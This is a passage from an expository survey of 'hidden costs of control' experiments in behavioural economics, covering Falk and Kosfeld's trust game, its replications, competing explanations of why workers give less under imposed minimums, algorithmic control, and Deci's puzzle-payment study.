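Free workers transferred about the same amount in all three groups. Controlled workers transferred less, and the gap was widest where the minimum was lowest. A minimum of 5 points, meant to protect the employer from the least generous workers, halved the employer's average earnings. With a minimum of 20, control made almost no difference. Employers who could impose only a low minimum therefore earned more by leaving workers free, but if they were determined to control, the highest available minimum was best.

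Burdin and colleagues later used the original data to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals for these differences. The interval for the loss from control was 8.5 to 17.4 points at a minimum of 5, and 2.8 to 8.2 points at a minimum of 10. At a minimum of 20, it ran from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 5.7, so the experiment could not show whether a strict minimum helped or hurt.

Workers' responses to control varied widely. When the minimum was 10, 57 percent transferred less when controlled than when free, 18 percent transferred the same amount and 25 percent transferred more. When Falk and Kosfeld asked workers how they felt about control, those who had cut their transfers mentioned distrust and a loss of autonomy most often. Later experimenters have tried to separate these two explanations.

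Most employers in the original study avoided the mistake, and only 29 percent imposed the minimum of 10. When Falk and Kosfeld asked employers what they expected workers to do, those who left workers free tended to expect more from free workers than from controlled ones, and those who imposed the minimum tended to expect the opposite.

### Splitting the effect of control in two

The fall in the average transfer understates how strongly some workers reacted, because the minimum also forced the least generous workers to give more. Falk and Kosfeld separated the two effects. Write *x*<sub>F</sub> for what a worker transfers when free, *x*<sub>C</sub> for what the same worker transfers when controlled, and *m* for the minimum. A worker whose attitude did not change would transfer *x*<sub>F</sub> if that already met the minimum, and *m* if it did not. This amount is the larger of the two numbers,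 max(*x*<sub>F</sub>, *m*), and it divides the total change into two parts:

*x*<sub>C</sub> − *x*<sub>F</sub> = [max(*x*<sub>F</sub>, *m*) − *x*<sub>F</sub>] + [*x*<sub>C</sub> − max(*x*<sub>F</sub>, *m*)]

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The direct effect is the disciplining effect of the minimum, and it can never be negative. The indirect effect is the change in what the worker gives voluntarily. When it is negative, it is the hidden cost of control. Take two invented workers, Anna and Ben, who face a minimum of 10:

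| Worker | Free | Controlled | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 10 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Ben | 30 | 12 | 0 | −18 | −18 |

If an employer has both workers, the minimum raises Anna's transfer by 6 points and lowers Ben's by 18. The employer receives double what the workers transfer, so the minimum reduces the employer's earnings by 24 points.

Anna may dislike the minimum as much as Ben does, but she can't show it, because 10 is the least she can give. The indirect effect therefore includes only displeasure that workers could act on. This matters most at a minimum of 20, where a worker who would freely have given 25 can give at most 5 points less. So the small net loss at 20 is not evidence that workers minded a strict rule less than a weak one.

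The average loss at a minimum of 10 can be rebuilt in the same way from the different kinds of worker. The 18 percent who did not react contribute nothing. Suppose that the 25 percent who gave more went from 0 to 10, which is all the minimum could force out of them. They then raised the average by 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 points. For the average still to fall by 5.5 points, the 57 percent who gave less must have lowered it by 8 points, which means that each of them cut about 14:

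(0.25 × 10) − (0.57 × 14) ≈ −5.5

If the minimum raised the first group's transfers by less than 10, the second group's cuts were somewhat smaller. Either way, an employer who imposed the minimum gained a little from one worker in four but lost more because over half of the rest transferred less.

### Minimums that the employer did not choose

Falk and Kosfeld also tested whether workers were reacting to the minimum itself or to the employer's decision to impose it. In an additional treatment, the experimenters, rather than the employer, set the minimum at 10. These workers had the same options as workers whose employer had imposed the minimum, but they transferred more. The smaller range of choices therefore cannot explain the low transfers in the main version.

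Burdin and colleagues instead had a third person decide whether to impose the minimum of 10. This person received a fixed $5, regardless of the transfer. Unlike workers in Falk and Kosfeld's extra treatment, these workers knew that someone could have chosen not to impose the minimum, but they had no reason to blame or thank the employer for the decision.

Control now raised the average transfer of the 53 workers from 12.9 points to 18.0. Only two of them gave less when controlled. This also answers the worry that some workers might name two different numbers out of carelessness under the strategy method. If carelessness were common, many more than two workers should have given less under the third person's control.

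The two comparisons suggest different explanations, however. In Falk and Kosfeld's study, workers gave less under a minimum that the employer chose than under one that the experimenters set, as if they were punishing control. Burdin and colleagues found that controlled workers gave about the same whoever imposed the minimum, 17.5 points when it was the employer and 18.0 when it was the third person. Free workers gave 21.2 points when the employer had decided not to control them but 12.9 when the third person had made that decision, which looks more like a reward for trust than a punishment for distrust.

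Falk and Kosfeld also added wages to the game, so that the employer chose both the wage and whether to impose the minimum. Higher pay brought larger transfers, as in the gift-exchange experiments, but control still had a hidden cost. An employer who pays well can therefore lose some of the benefit by also imposing a minimum.

### Repeating the experiment

In *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the treatment with a minimum of 10. They too found that control had hidden costs, but they considered the replication unsuccessful because it did not reproduce the net loss to employers.

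Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) found much the same in a larger study, *Hidden costs of control*, which repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times each, using 476 students in Jena, Germany, and Trento, Italy. Hidden costs were common, but they were significantly larger than the benefits of control in only one of the eight treatments. At a minimum of 10, between 41 and 45 percent of workers gave less when controlled, compared with 57 percent in the original study.

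Small groups explain part of the difference. With 476 subjects in eight treatments, each treatment had only about 30 workers, less than half as many as the original, and a real loss can easily fail to reach statistical significance with so few. But a rough calculation from the spread of the original data suggests that a loss as large as the original one would be significant almost every time at a minimum of 5, and about 70 percent of the time at a minimum of 10. If the original averages had applied in Jena and Trento, six or seven of the eight treatments should have shown a significant loss, so the typical loss there was probably smaller.

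The repetition by Burdin and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which had 38 workers and a minimum of 10, shows that a successful replication can differ only slightly from a failed one.

| | Falk and Kosfeld | Burdin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average transfer, free | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| Average transfer, controlled | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Workers who gave less when controlled | 57% | 42% |
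| Workers who gave the same | 18% | 21% |
| Workers who gave more when controlled | 25% | 37% |
| Employers who imposed the minimum | 29% | 63% |

Controlled workers gave the same average amount in both studies, and free workers gave only 1.8 points less in Massachusetts than in the original study. The estimated loss from control in Massachusetts was 3.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 8.2. This interval includes zero, so the loss was not statistically significant, but it also includes the original loss of 5.5. The Massachusetts experiment is therefore weak evidence for a net loss rather than evidence against one.

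Burdin and colleagues also report how much each kind of worker gave, which allows an exact version of the earlier calculation. Workers who gave less when controlled went from giving 36.2 points to giving 18.8, and those who gave more went from 1.9 to 11.6.

| Reaction to control | Share of workers | Change in transfer | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave less | 42% | −17.4 | −7.3 |
| Gave the same | 21% | 0 | 0 |
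| Gave more | 37% | +9.7 | +3.6 |
| All workers | 100% | | −3.8 |

Each worker who took offense at the minimum cost the employer nearly twice as much as the employer gained by imposing it on a selfish worker, who would otherwise have given almost nothing. Control therefore breaks even when there are about 1.8 selfish workers for every offended one. Differences in the share of selfish students may explain why the net loss varies so much between universities, even though hidden costs keep appearing.

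The amounts of money were small. Each point was worth 20 cents in Massachusetts, so a worker who would otherwise have given nothing lost $2 under the minimum, and the employer gained $4. Employers lost an estimated average of about $1.50 each by imposing the minimum.

FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 2012 study and records the outcome as "mixed". That label is fair but needs explaining. The replications support the claim that a large minority of workers give less when an employer imposes a weak minimum, but they give much less support to the claim that employers usually lose by imposing one. In their own experiments, Kessler and Leider found that control harmed employers only under a narrow combination of conditions, including that the control was weak.

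Employers also imposed the minimum more often in the repetitions than in the original. In the treatments that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran, between 57 and 83 percent imposed the minimum of 10. Falk and Kosfeld's subjects may have trusted strangers more, which would fit the larger share of workers there who reacted badly to control. People who are rarely distrusted might take more offense at it, though the experiments did not test this.

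### When the money was hypothetical

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues added an experiment in which employers and workers faced the same choices as before but received a flat fee for taking part, so the points were worth no money. This time, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control.

A likely reason is that people making hypothetical choices can claim to be generous without giving up any money. A selfish worker playing for real money transfers nothing when free, so a minimum of 10 brings the employer 20 points. If the choice is hypothetical, the same worker may say that he would transfer 40 when free. The minimum then doesn't force him to transfer more, and the direct effect disappears. Any displeasure he expresses at being controlled still counts against the employer. Hypothetical choices can therefore make control look harmful even if people describe their displeasure accurately.

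Questionnaires about work have the same weakness. An employee who reads about a manager introducing a time clock can say that she would work hard without the clock and less hard with it, without having to put in any of that effort. Such surveys can show that people dislike control and why. They are poor evidence that an employer would lose by introducing it, because people who would work less without control have little reason to admit it.

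The same caution applies to evidence about AI agents or anyone else whose choices in an experiment have no consequences for them, but the 2012 study tested this only in students.

### Internet and laboratory

According to Frey, control should do more damage when the relationship is personal. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) tested a mild version of this in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements* by comparing people who met in a laboratory with people who took part over the internet, usually from home. They invited students at random from the same pools in Jena and Konstanz, Germany. Of the 440 who took part, 208 came to the laboratory and 232 logged on at a fixed time.

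Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Employers could leave them free or require at least 2 or at least 3, and workers again chose an effort for each of these options. The instructions described the free option as a requirement of at least 1, so they did not draw attention to the absence of control. Raising effort from 1 to 3 lowered the worker's earnings by only 3 points, from 99 to 96, but raised the employer's from 1 to 29. At effort 7, both earned 75. Everyone played ten rounds and changed partners every time, in an order that prevented a worker's behavior from influencing any employer the worker would meet later.

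The next table compares the average effort with what employers expected.

| Required minimum | Laboratory, actual | Laboratory, employers' guess | Internet, actual | Internet, employers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.15 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 4.02 | 3.60 | 3.82 |

Control raised average effort both in the laboratory and over the internet, but much more over the internet, because fewer gains were offset by workers withdrawing goodwill. In the laboratory, a minimum of 2 directly added about 0.49 units of effort from workers who would have given less, but indirectly lost 0.44 from workers who withdrew goodwill, leaving almost no net gain. Over the internet, the direct gain was similar, at 0.53, but the indirect loss was only 0.17. About 28 percent of laboratory workers gave less when controlled in most rounds, compared with 17 percent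 of internet workers.

Laboratory and internet participants worked about equally hard under the strictest minimum. They differed mainly when employers set no minimum, and the laboratory participants then worked harder. This fits Burdin and colleagues' finding that employers' restraint changed effort more than their control did. Internet participants reacted less to control, but this was no great advantage for employers because these participants had less goodwill to begin with.

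About half of the workers in each place gave the bare minimum at every level of control in most rounds. Facing these workers, employers in both places did best by requiring 3, and they did so in about two-thirds of their decisions. But employers in the laboratory made this choice partly because they overestimated its benefit. They expected a minimum of 3 to raise effort by 1.09, but it raised effort by 0.17, because workers gave more effort without that minimum, and less with it, than employers expected.

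Experience did little to correct the employers, because after each round they learned only what their worker had done under the control they had chosen. An employer who always required 3 saw workers giving 3 or 4 and never found out that some would have given 7 if left free. Distrust can therefore persist even where it is costly. Many managers likewise do not see how their staff would behave under looser rules.

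Of the people who signed up for sessions, 91 percent turned up in the laboratory and 92 percent online, so the internet group probably did not contain many more people who were unwilling to travel. Internet subjects waited about three days for their money. If the delay made the money feel less real, the hypothetical experiment suggests that control should have worked worse for them, but it worked better.

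Applying the result to people who work from home is harder. Employers in the experiment could see exactly how much effort they received, while real employers can't, which is often why they allow or forbid home working. Employees may also regard permission to work from home as a favor and try harder in return, but these students did not choose where to take part. Those in the laboratory had seen other participants before the session, but they sat in private cubicles and did not know who their partners were. Even this small difference in distance changed the result, which suggests that ordinary working relationships could matter more.

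A more recent laboratory experiment, *Control aversion in hierarchies* (2025), supports this view. Workers reacted more negatively to control imposed by their direct superior than to control imposed by someone further up the hierarchy. A company that must impose an unpopular rule might therefore do less damage if the rule comes from head office rather than from the manager who relies on the team's goodwill.

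### A minimum in a real task

In all of these games, workers transferred points or chose numbers. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, used an actual task and also varied who imposed the minimum. In their online experiment, 244 workers had 90 seconds per round to move on-screen sliders to the exact midpoint of a line. Each worker had the same employer for all five rounds, and worker and employer each earned 12 points for every correctly placed slider.

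Before each round, either the employer or a simple algorithm decided whether to set a minimum. The algorithm set one at random with a 50% chance, though participants knew only that an algorithm would decide. A worker who missed the minimum earned nothing for that round, while the employer still earned 12 points per slider. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. Anyone could manage 4, and 26 was about the average performance in similar experiments.

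Workers performed better when a human employer imposed a minimum, but not when the algorithm did. Stricter minimums from a human employer did not reduce performance. Workers therefore tried harder when a person had set the target, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Falk and Kosfeld's result.

The payoffs explain much of the contrast. Falk and Kosfeld's workers lost money with every point they gave, so anything above the minimum was a gift they could withdraw. The slider workers earned money with every slider, and an offended worker who slowed down would have lost as much as the employer, so hidden costs were unlikely to appear in output. The size of the human effect is also somewhat uncertain, because the employers chose when to impose a minimum, and those who did may have differed from those who did not.

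Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also looked for a hidden cost after the slider task. Each worker received 100 points and could send any number of them to the same employer. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the employer decided how much to return, so sending points was a sign of trust. Workers whom a human employer had controlled were less likely to send any points. Control had increased output but reduced some of the workers' trust in their employers, which counting sliders alone would not have shown.

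## Why control lowers effort, and when it does not

Many workers give less when an employer imposes a minimum, even one they would have exceeded anyway. Economists have explained this reaction in at least six ways. Most explanations assume that workers learn something when an employer controls them, but they differ on what.

### What workers might conclude from control

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003) considered what workers can infer about a job from an employer's incentives. An employer often knows better than a new recruit how hard a task is, or how good the recruit is likely to be at it. Recruits under close supervision may therefore conclude that the work is unpleasant or that they are bad at it, and lose motivation.

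Kessler and Leider's *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (2014) summarizes three more explanations. In Dirk Sliwka's (2007) explanation, some workers do not know whether most people around them are selfish or cooperative. The employer knows more, so these workers take control as a sign that selfishness is normal. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2008) assume that people want others to think well of them, and care most about the opinion of generous people. Selfish people tend to expect selfishness, so an employer who controls probably thinks poorly of the worker and is probably selfish too. The worker therefore has less reason to impress that employer. In Ferdinand von Siemens's (2013) explanation, control is unkind because it would hurt a worker who turned out to be selfish. Leaving the worker free is therefore kind, and reciprocal workers return the kindness.

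Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, suggest that control reveals how much the employer expects. Workers who would feel guilty about disappointing the employer give what they think the employer expects, so they give less if the employer seems to expect little.

Workers may also dislike losing autonomy, whoever restricts their choices and for whatever reason. This is the only one of the six explanations in which workers learn nothing from being controlled.

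The explanations make different predictions about when control is harmless.

| Explanation | Why the worker gives less | When control should do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the job | The job must be hard, or the worker bad at it | The worker already knows what the job costs |
| Norm | Most people must be shirking | The person who controls knows no more about other people than the worker does |
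| Expectations | The employer must be expecting little | The employer plainly has some other reason to control |
| Esteem | The employer's good opinion is not worth earning | Generous employers would control too |
| Reciprocity | The employer has been unkind | Someone other than the employer made the decision |
| Autonomy | The restriction is unpleasant | Never, if the restriction stays the same |

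### When control reveals a norm

A simplified version of the norm explanation, with invented numbers, shows when an employer gains by trusting workers. Suppose that generous workers always transfer 40 points, selfish workers always transfer as little as they can, and the rest are conformists, who do what they believe most of the others do. Only the employer knows how many of each type there are, so conformists judge by the employer's choice. They assume that an employer who sets no minimum has mostly generous workers, and that one who sets a minimum of 10 has mostly selfish workers.

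| | Mostly generous workforce | Mostly selfish workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Always generous | 50% | 10% |
| Always selfish | 30% | 70% |
| Conformists | 20% | 20% |
| Average transfer, free | 28 | 12 |
| Average transfer, minimum of 10 | 25 | 13 |

Control raises each selfish worker's transfer from 0 to 10, but lowers each conformist's from 40 to 10. Write *s* for the share of selfish workers, *k* for the share of conformists, *h* for a generous transfer and *m* for the minimum. Trust pays when

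*k*(*h* − *m*) > *sm*

The employer on the left should therefore leave workers free, and the employer on the right should control them. This also makes the conformists' assumption correct. An employer with mostly selfish workers could remove the minimum to try to fool the conformists, but would get 12 points instead of 13.

The example works only if the employer is better informed than the workers. A manager who has read hundreds of personnel files knows more about a firm's habits than a new employee does. Two students at the start of a laboratory experiment are about equally uninformed, so the norm explanation fits firms better than most of the experiments.

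### Living up to expectations

Schnedler and Vadovic applied their explanation to Falk and Kosfeld's game, in which the worker has 120 points and the employer receives double the transfer *x*. Let μ be the transfer that the worker thinks the employer expects, and let θ measure how much the worker minds disappointing the employer. The worker's satisfaction is

*u* = 120 − *x* − θ · max[0, 2(μ − *x*)]

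The last term is guilt. It contains a 2 because the employer loses two points for every point the worker holds back. Holding back one point therefore saves the worker 1 and adds 2θ of guilt. If θ is greater than ½, the guilt outweighs the saving and the worker gives exactly μ, since giving more would lose the worker points without relieving any guilt. A worker whose θ is below ½ acts selfishly.

If a worker believes that the employer expects 30 from a free worker and 15 from a controlled one, the employer earns 60 points by leaving the worker free and 30 by imposing control. If the worker believes that the employer expects 30 either way, control does no damage. Two workplaces with identical people could therefore settle into different habits, which Schnedler and Vadovic call the "open-door" and "closed-door" equilibria. Employers leave workers free where workers think that control means low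 expectations, and control them where workers think the opposite.

They then define control as legitimate in a worker's eyes when μ<sub>C</sub> is at least as high as μ<sub>F</sub>. Control therefore has hidden costs only when workers consider it illegitimate, but this is nearly true by definition. The model does not explain where the workers' beliefs come from. An experiment can, however, test Schnedler and Vadovic's conjecture that workers accept control more readily if it is not aimed at one particular person, or if it protects something the employer already owns. Companies seem to share this view. Schnedler and Vadovic quote a code of conduct in which the telephone company Verizon justified searching desks and reading email as a way to protect employees and company assets.

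### When the employer has a good reason

Schnedler and Vadovic tested both parts of the conjecture at the University of Mannheim. In the baseline version, which copied Falk and Kosfeld's treatment with a minimum of 10, about 37 percent of workers gave less when controlled, and 18 percent cut their transfers by at least 10 points. The indirect effect of control, the change in what workers gave voluntarily, was a loss of 6.9 points.

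In another version, employers had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as possible. They decided on the minimum before knowing whether their partner was the program or a person. A human worker who faced the minimum could therefore think that the employer was guarding against the program.

The last version changed only the starting point. The worker began with 110 points and the employer with 20, and the worker could either give points or take up to 10 of the employer's. Taking 10 left the worker with 120 and the employer with nothing, as a transfer of 0 did in the baseline. The possible outcomes were the same as before, but control now prevented the worker from taking points, which looked like theft.

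Hidden costs were significantly lower in both of these versions than in the baseline. Since control removed the same options each time, a dislike of restriction cannot explain the difference. The theft version is also hard to reconcile with theories in which workers judge an employer's kindness only by the final payoffs, because the payoffs did not change. Workers seem to have considered whether a reasonable person in the employer's position would have wanted protection. Real employers can try to influence that judgment by giving their reasons, and a field study of explained and unexplained surveillance tested whether this helps.

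### A rule that binds both sides

Workers may also object less to a rule if the employer has to follow it too or if they had some say in it. For example, clerks may object less to a requirement to arrive by nine if it also applies to their managers, or if the managers negotiated it with a union rather than just announcing it. Research on procedural fairness, which concerns how people make decisions rather than what they decide, suggests this. Kessler and Leider cite a 1990 experiment in which people who voted on a tax system became more productive than people who had one imposed on them.

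Kessler and Leider tested the idea on 464 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students played 20 rounds of Falk and Kosfeld's game with changing partners and a minimum transfer of only 4 points. Before each round, a pair could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the worker would transfer 40 points. Kessler and Leider added this step to raise transfers, because control can only reduce goodwill that already exists.

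In the baseline treatment, players learned their roles and the employer then decided whether to impose the minimum. In the "mutual minimum" treatment, one player decided before the roles were drawn, and the minimum applied to whoever became the worker. In the "consent" treatment, the minimum applied only if both players had asked for it. The table shows the average transfer by workers in pairs that had agreed on 40, split by whether the other player wanted the minimum.

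| Treatment | Other player did not want the minimum | Other player wanted the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Mutual minimum | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Consent | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Asking for the minimum lowered transfers by 5.7 points in the baseline and by 2.3 points when it could bind either player, but raised them by 2.4 points when both had to agree. In a further treatment, one player could impose the minimum on the other before the roles were drawn but could not be bound by it. Workers reacted about as badly as in the baseline, which ruled out timing as the cause of these differences.

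The benefit of consent is well supported, but part of it arises because workers who had asked for the minimum themselves gave less if their partner had refused it. They may have suspected that the partner had been planning to give nothing. Their lower effort reduced the 19.8 in the table. When neither player asked for the minimum, workers gave 27.0.

A mutual minimum, which also binds the person who sets it, may cause less offense, but the evidence for this is weaker and not conclusive. When Kessler and Leider compared each person's decisions across rounds, the loss from control among pairs with an agreement was 3.1 points in the baseline and 2.3 with a mutual minimum, hardly a difference. Across all pairs, including those without an agreement, the loss was 2.2 points in the baseline and about zero with a mutual minimum.

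Kessler and Leider argue that only the esteem explanation fits their results. To see why, suppose that a share *p* of players would give nothing if left free, and ignore any offense that workers take. An employer who imposes the minimum of 4 then gains 8*p* points on average. Someone who decides before the roles are drawn has only a half chance of becoming the employer, so the expected gain is 4*p*. Selfish players also have a half chance of becoming the worker and having to give 4 points, an expected loss of 2. They therefore gain by imposing the minimum only if 4*p* is greater than 2, meaning that more than half of the other players would give nothing. Generous players lose nothing as workers, since they would give more than 4 anyway. Imposing a mutual minimum is therefore no longer a clear sign of selfishness, and workers have less reason to disregard the opinion of someone who does it.

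Kessler and Leider's case against the other explanations is less convincing. They reject the norm explanation because everybody played both roles and no employer knew more than the worker, which is a fair objection. They reject von Siemens's version of reciprocity because economists do not usually describe people as kind or unkind to themselves. By that reasoning, a mutual minimum should seem as unkind as a one-sided one. Yet people commonly think better of someone who accepts the same rule as everyone else. Kessler and Leider also say they did not design the experiment to test any of these models.

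Kessler and Leider did find that people differed clearly in how they reacted to control, depending on how often they had used it themselves. Those who had imposed the minimum in less than two-thirds of their own turns as employer gave about 6 points less when someone else imposed it on them. Those who had imposed it more often did not react. People who regard control as an ordinary precaution apparently do not take it personally. The result held when they classified people by their first decision as employer and looked only at later rounds, so it does not merely reflect people who came to dislike control and then stopped using it.

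In additional sessions, the researchers removed each of the conditions under which control had lowered effort in the baseline. When pairs could not make an agreement, free workers gave 16.4 points and controlled workers 14.9, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. When the minimum was 10 instead of 4, free workers in pairs with an agreement gave 29.5 points and controlled workers 28.2. Control still reduced the share of workers in those sessions who gave at least 40 from 57 to 46 percent, so some workers minded the stricter rule, but it forced others to give enough extra to make up for the loss.

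### Insiders and outsiders

Frey expected control to do the most damage between people who know each other. Masella, Meier and Zahn (2012), in *Incentives and Group Identity*, tested a related idea by creating groups in the laboratory. They sorted 128 students in Mannheim by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, let the members of each group chat while answering quiz questions, and promised €8 to each member of the group with the better score. Each worker then played once with an employer from the same group and once with an employer from the other group. Workers had 24 points, the experimenters tripled whatever a worker gave, and the employer could require the worker to give at least 1.

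Workers gave members of their own group 6.1 points when free and 4.9 when controlled, compared with 3.4 and 2.5 for members of the other group. Control lowered both figures by about 1 point, which seems to contradict Frey, but two opposite effects were nearly canceling out. Masella and colleagues found this from workers' answers when asked whether they expected the employer to control them.

| | Employer from same group | Employer from other group |
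|---|---|---|
| Gave more than 1 point when free | 86% | 66% |
| Share of these workers who expected control | 21% | 57% |
| Average cut by those who did not expect control | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Average cut by those who expected control | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Gave nothing when free | 12% | 28% |
| Net loss from control, all workers | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Workers rarely expected control from their own group, and those who did not expect it made larger cuts. But whatever they expected, they cut more when the employer was an outsider, as if they saw the same rule as more hostile. The first five rows explain the net loss. In the same group, the 86 percent who had something to withdraw cut their transfers by about 1.6 points on average, and the minimum raised the 12 percent who had given nothing by 1 point each:

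(0.86 × 1.6) − (0.12 × 1) ≈ 1.2

With outsiders, the average cut was larger, at about 1.9 points, but fewer workers had anything to withdraw and more were giving nothing.

Masella and colleagues did not assign the workers' expectations at random, and they asked about them only after the workers had made their choices. Some workers may therefore have justified a large cut in effort by saying that they had expected trust. The extra hostility toward outsiders is also statistically weaker than the effect of expectations. Even so, the experiment shows that an unchanged total can hide two different reactions.

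### Shared experience

In *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control*, Riener and Wiederhold tried to create a stronger bond than a shared taste in paintings by giving pairs of people a joint task. Each partner had 50 units to divide between a private account and a joint one. The joint account paid each of them double the smaller of the two contributions, so each did best by contributing everything if the other did too. They could discuss the task by online chat, and afterward they rated each other's fairness. Other subjects spent this time alone, moving sliders on a screen. Everyone then played a version of the control game in which the worker had 117 points and the employer could require nothing, 6 points or 21. The table gives average transfers.

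| Required minimum | Worked alone first | Shared a task first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 28.5 |
| 21 | 28.1 | 35.1 |

The shared task raised transfers at every level of control. It may also have made weak control more damaging. A minimum of 6 lowered transfers by 3.6 points among workers who had started alone and by 8.0 among those who had shared the task, but the difference of 4.4 points is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it might be chance. Workers who had shared the task still gave more under weak control than the others gave without control. Building a good relationship with workers therefore raised effort even if the employer later imposed a weak minimum.

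In a smaller treatment, subjects did the shared task but then played the control game with a new partner. These workers behaved like those who had started alone, so a generally cooperative mood was not enough to produce the stronger reaction to control, though only 18 workers took part. In the main treatment, the stronger reaction came from pairs who had rated each other as fair. Workers who had shared the task also reduced their transfers when control went beyond what they had expected, while those who had started alone did not.

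This agrees with Masella and colleagues' finding that control hurts more when workers expect trust. The two experiments found different total effects of a closer relationship, probably because they used different comparison groups. Masella and colleagues compared insiders with members of a rival group, and workers seem to have seen control by a rival as hostile. Riener and Wiederhold compared partners with strangers, with no rival group involved, so no such hostility offset the partners' disappointment.

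Crowding out in Dickinson and Villeval's monitoring experiment depended on a personal relationship and on the employer's stake in output. In the version without that stake, the employer received a flat 180 points before paying the worker. Dickinson and Villeval expected workers to see checks as enforcing a rule against shirking in this version, and as greed when the employer had a stake in output. But the flat-fee employers still had some financial interest in checking, because they kept 40 or 80 points of the wage whenever they caught a worker shirking.

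Monitoring also cost the employer money in this experiment. A 50 percent chance of a check cost 15 points and was enough to deter a typical selfish worker, while a guaranteed check cost 84. Workers who faced a higher chance than 50 percent could see that their employer was paying extra to watch them, which may be why crowding out appeared only above that level.

### When an algorithm decides

A minimum that an algorithm imposes at random does not reflect an employer's opinion of the worker or any intent to harm. If workers react to what control reveals about the employer, they should mind this minimum less than one a person has chosen. If they dislike the restriction itself, they should mind both equally.

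Output in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's slider experiment is a poor guide to this question, because slowing down in protest would have cost workers money. The finding that human control raised output is also less certain than it sounds. It appears only when all five rounds are combined, and not in the first round, which the researchers had planned to use for their main test. Controlled workers performed about equally well whether a person or an algorithm had controlled them. The difference came mainly from uncontrolled workers, who did somewhat better when an algorithm had left them free than when a person had. If workers were repaying a human employer's trust, they should have done better when a person had left them free.

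The workers' questionnaire answers fit the idea of an offensive choice much better. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling asked them to rate their motivation with and without control on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who decided | Motivation when free | Motivation when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Human employer | 4.01 | 3.39 |
| Algorithm | 3.83 | 3.81 |

Control lowered workers' reported motivation only when a person, rather than an algorithm, had chosen it. When the minimum was 4 sliders, which anyone could manage, workers also rated the decision to control as less kind when it came from a human employer (55 out of 100) than from an algorithm (71). An employer could hardly claim to need such a low minimum, so the choice to impose it may have looked like plain distrust. These comparisons were exploratory, and workers lost nothing by saying they felt less motivated.

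Trust followed a different pattern. Workers who had faced control were less likely to send their employer any points afterward, and whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision had no detectable effect. They may have resented the restriction itself, or blamed the employer because the algorithm acted on the employer's behalf. There were also too few workers to rule out a modest difference.

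Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe a laboratory experiment by Strobel (2025) with stated effort, in which workers chose significantly higher effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. Handing decisions to a machine may therefore make control less insulting, but it may also weaken workers' wish to do well for another person. Neither experiment gave the machine much power. In the slider task, a worker who missed the minimum could lose at most one round's pay.

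### Which explanations survive

Bénabou and Tirole's explanation cannot account for the transfer games, because workers there know exactly what every point they transfer costs them. It could still matter in real jobs, where a trainee may well wonder whether close supervision reflects his manager's opinion of his ability.

The norm explanation fits poorly with the experiment by Burdin and colleagues, in which a third person with nothing at stake decided whether to impose the minimum. A third person who imposed it showed as low an opinion of people in general as an employer would have, so workers who copy what they think others do should have given less, but only 2 of 53 did. However, the third person had no special knowledge of how other students behaved, and a personnel manager with such knowledge might be more persuasive.

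Loss of autonomy is not the main cause in these games either. Workers gave more under a minimum set by the experimenters than under the same minimum set by an employer, and fewer hidden costs appeared when control prevented theft or guarded against a computer. The consent treatment is weaker evidence about autonomy, since people who have agreed to a rule may not feel they have lost any. All these restrictions were also very mild, lasting a few minutes and ruling out only choices that a generous worker would not have made. Someone whose supervisor dictates every movement for a whole shift gives up far more autonomy, and may resent that even if nobody meant it as an insult.

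The remaining explanations are expectations, esteem and reciprocity, and the experiments do little to separate them. Researchers could isolate the role of expectations by telling workers directly what the employer expects, since workers should then learn nothing more about expectations from being controlled. They could isolate esteem by keeping the employer from learning what the worker gave. Workers could then no longer impress the employer by giving more, but could still repay kindness or unkindness. The extra hostility toward outsiders in Masella and colleagues' experiment fits reciprocity best, since workers with the same expectations punished the same act more severely when they had reason to suspect the motive.

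All three surviving explanations require workers to believe that somebody chose to control them and could have done otherwise. The decision also has to seem to be about them. Workers were less offended when the employer might have been guarding against a computer, and perhaps when the employer might have had to follow the same rule. But the norm explanation and Bénabou and Tirole's need only a well-informed person to make a choice, which could be about the whole workforce or the job. The autonomy explanation doesn't require anyone to have made a choice, so only it would apply fully to a restriction that nobody had decided on.

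## Rewards, fines and threatened penalties

A required minimum takes away some of a worker's choices, while rewards and fines leave them all open but change how much the worker earns from each. A worker who faces a fine can still shirk and pay it. Psychologists studied rewards first, by paying people for tasks they would have done for nothing.

### Payment and interest in the task

In 1971 Edward Deci gave 24 students three sessions with an enjoyable puzzle, in which they fitted blocks together to copy set shapes. Half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed in the second session. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. Deci used the time they spent on the puzzle in those eight minutes as a measure of intrinsic motivation. The table gives the average times in seconds.

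| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the second session | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

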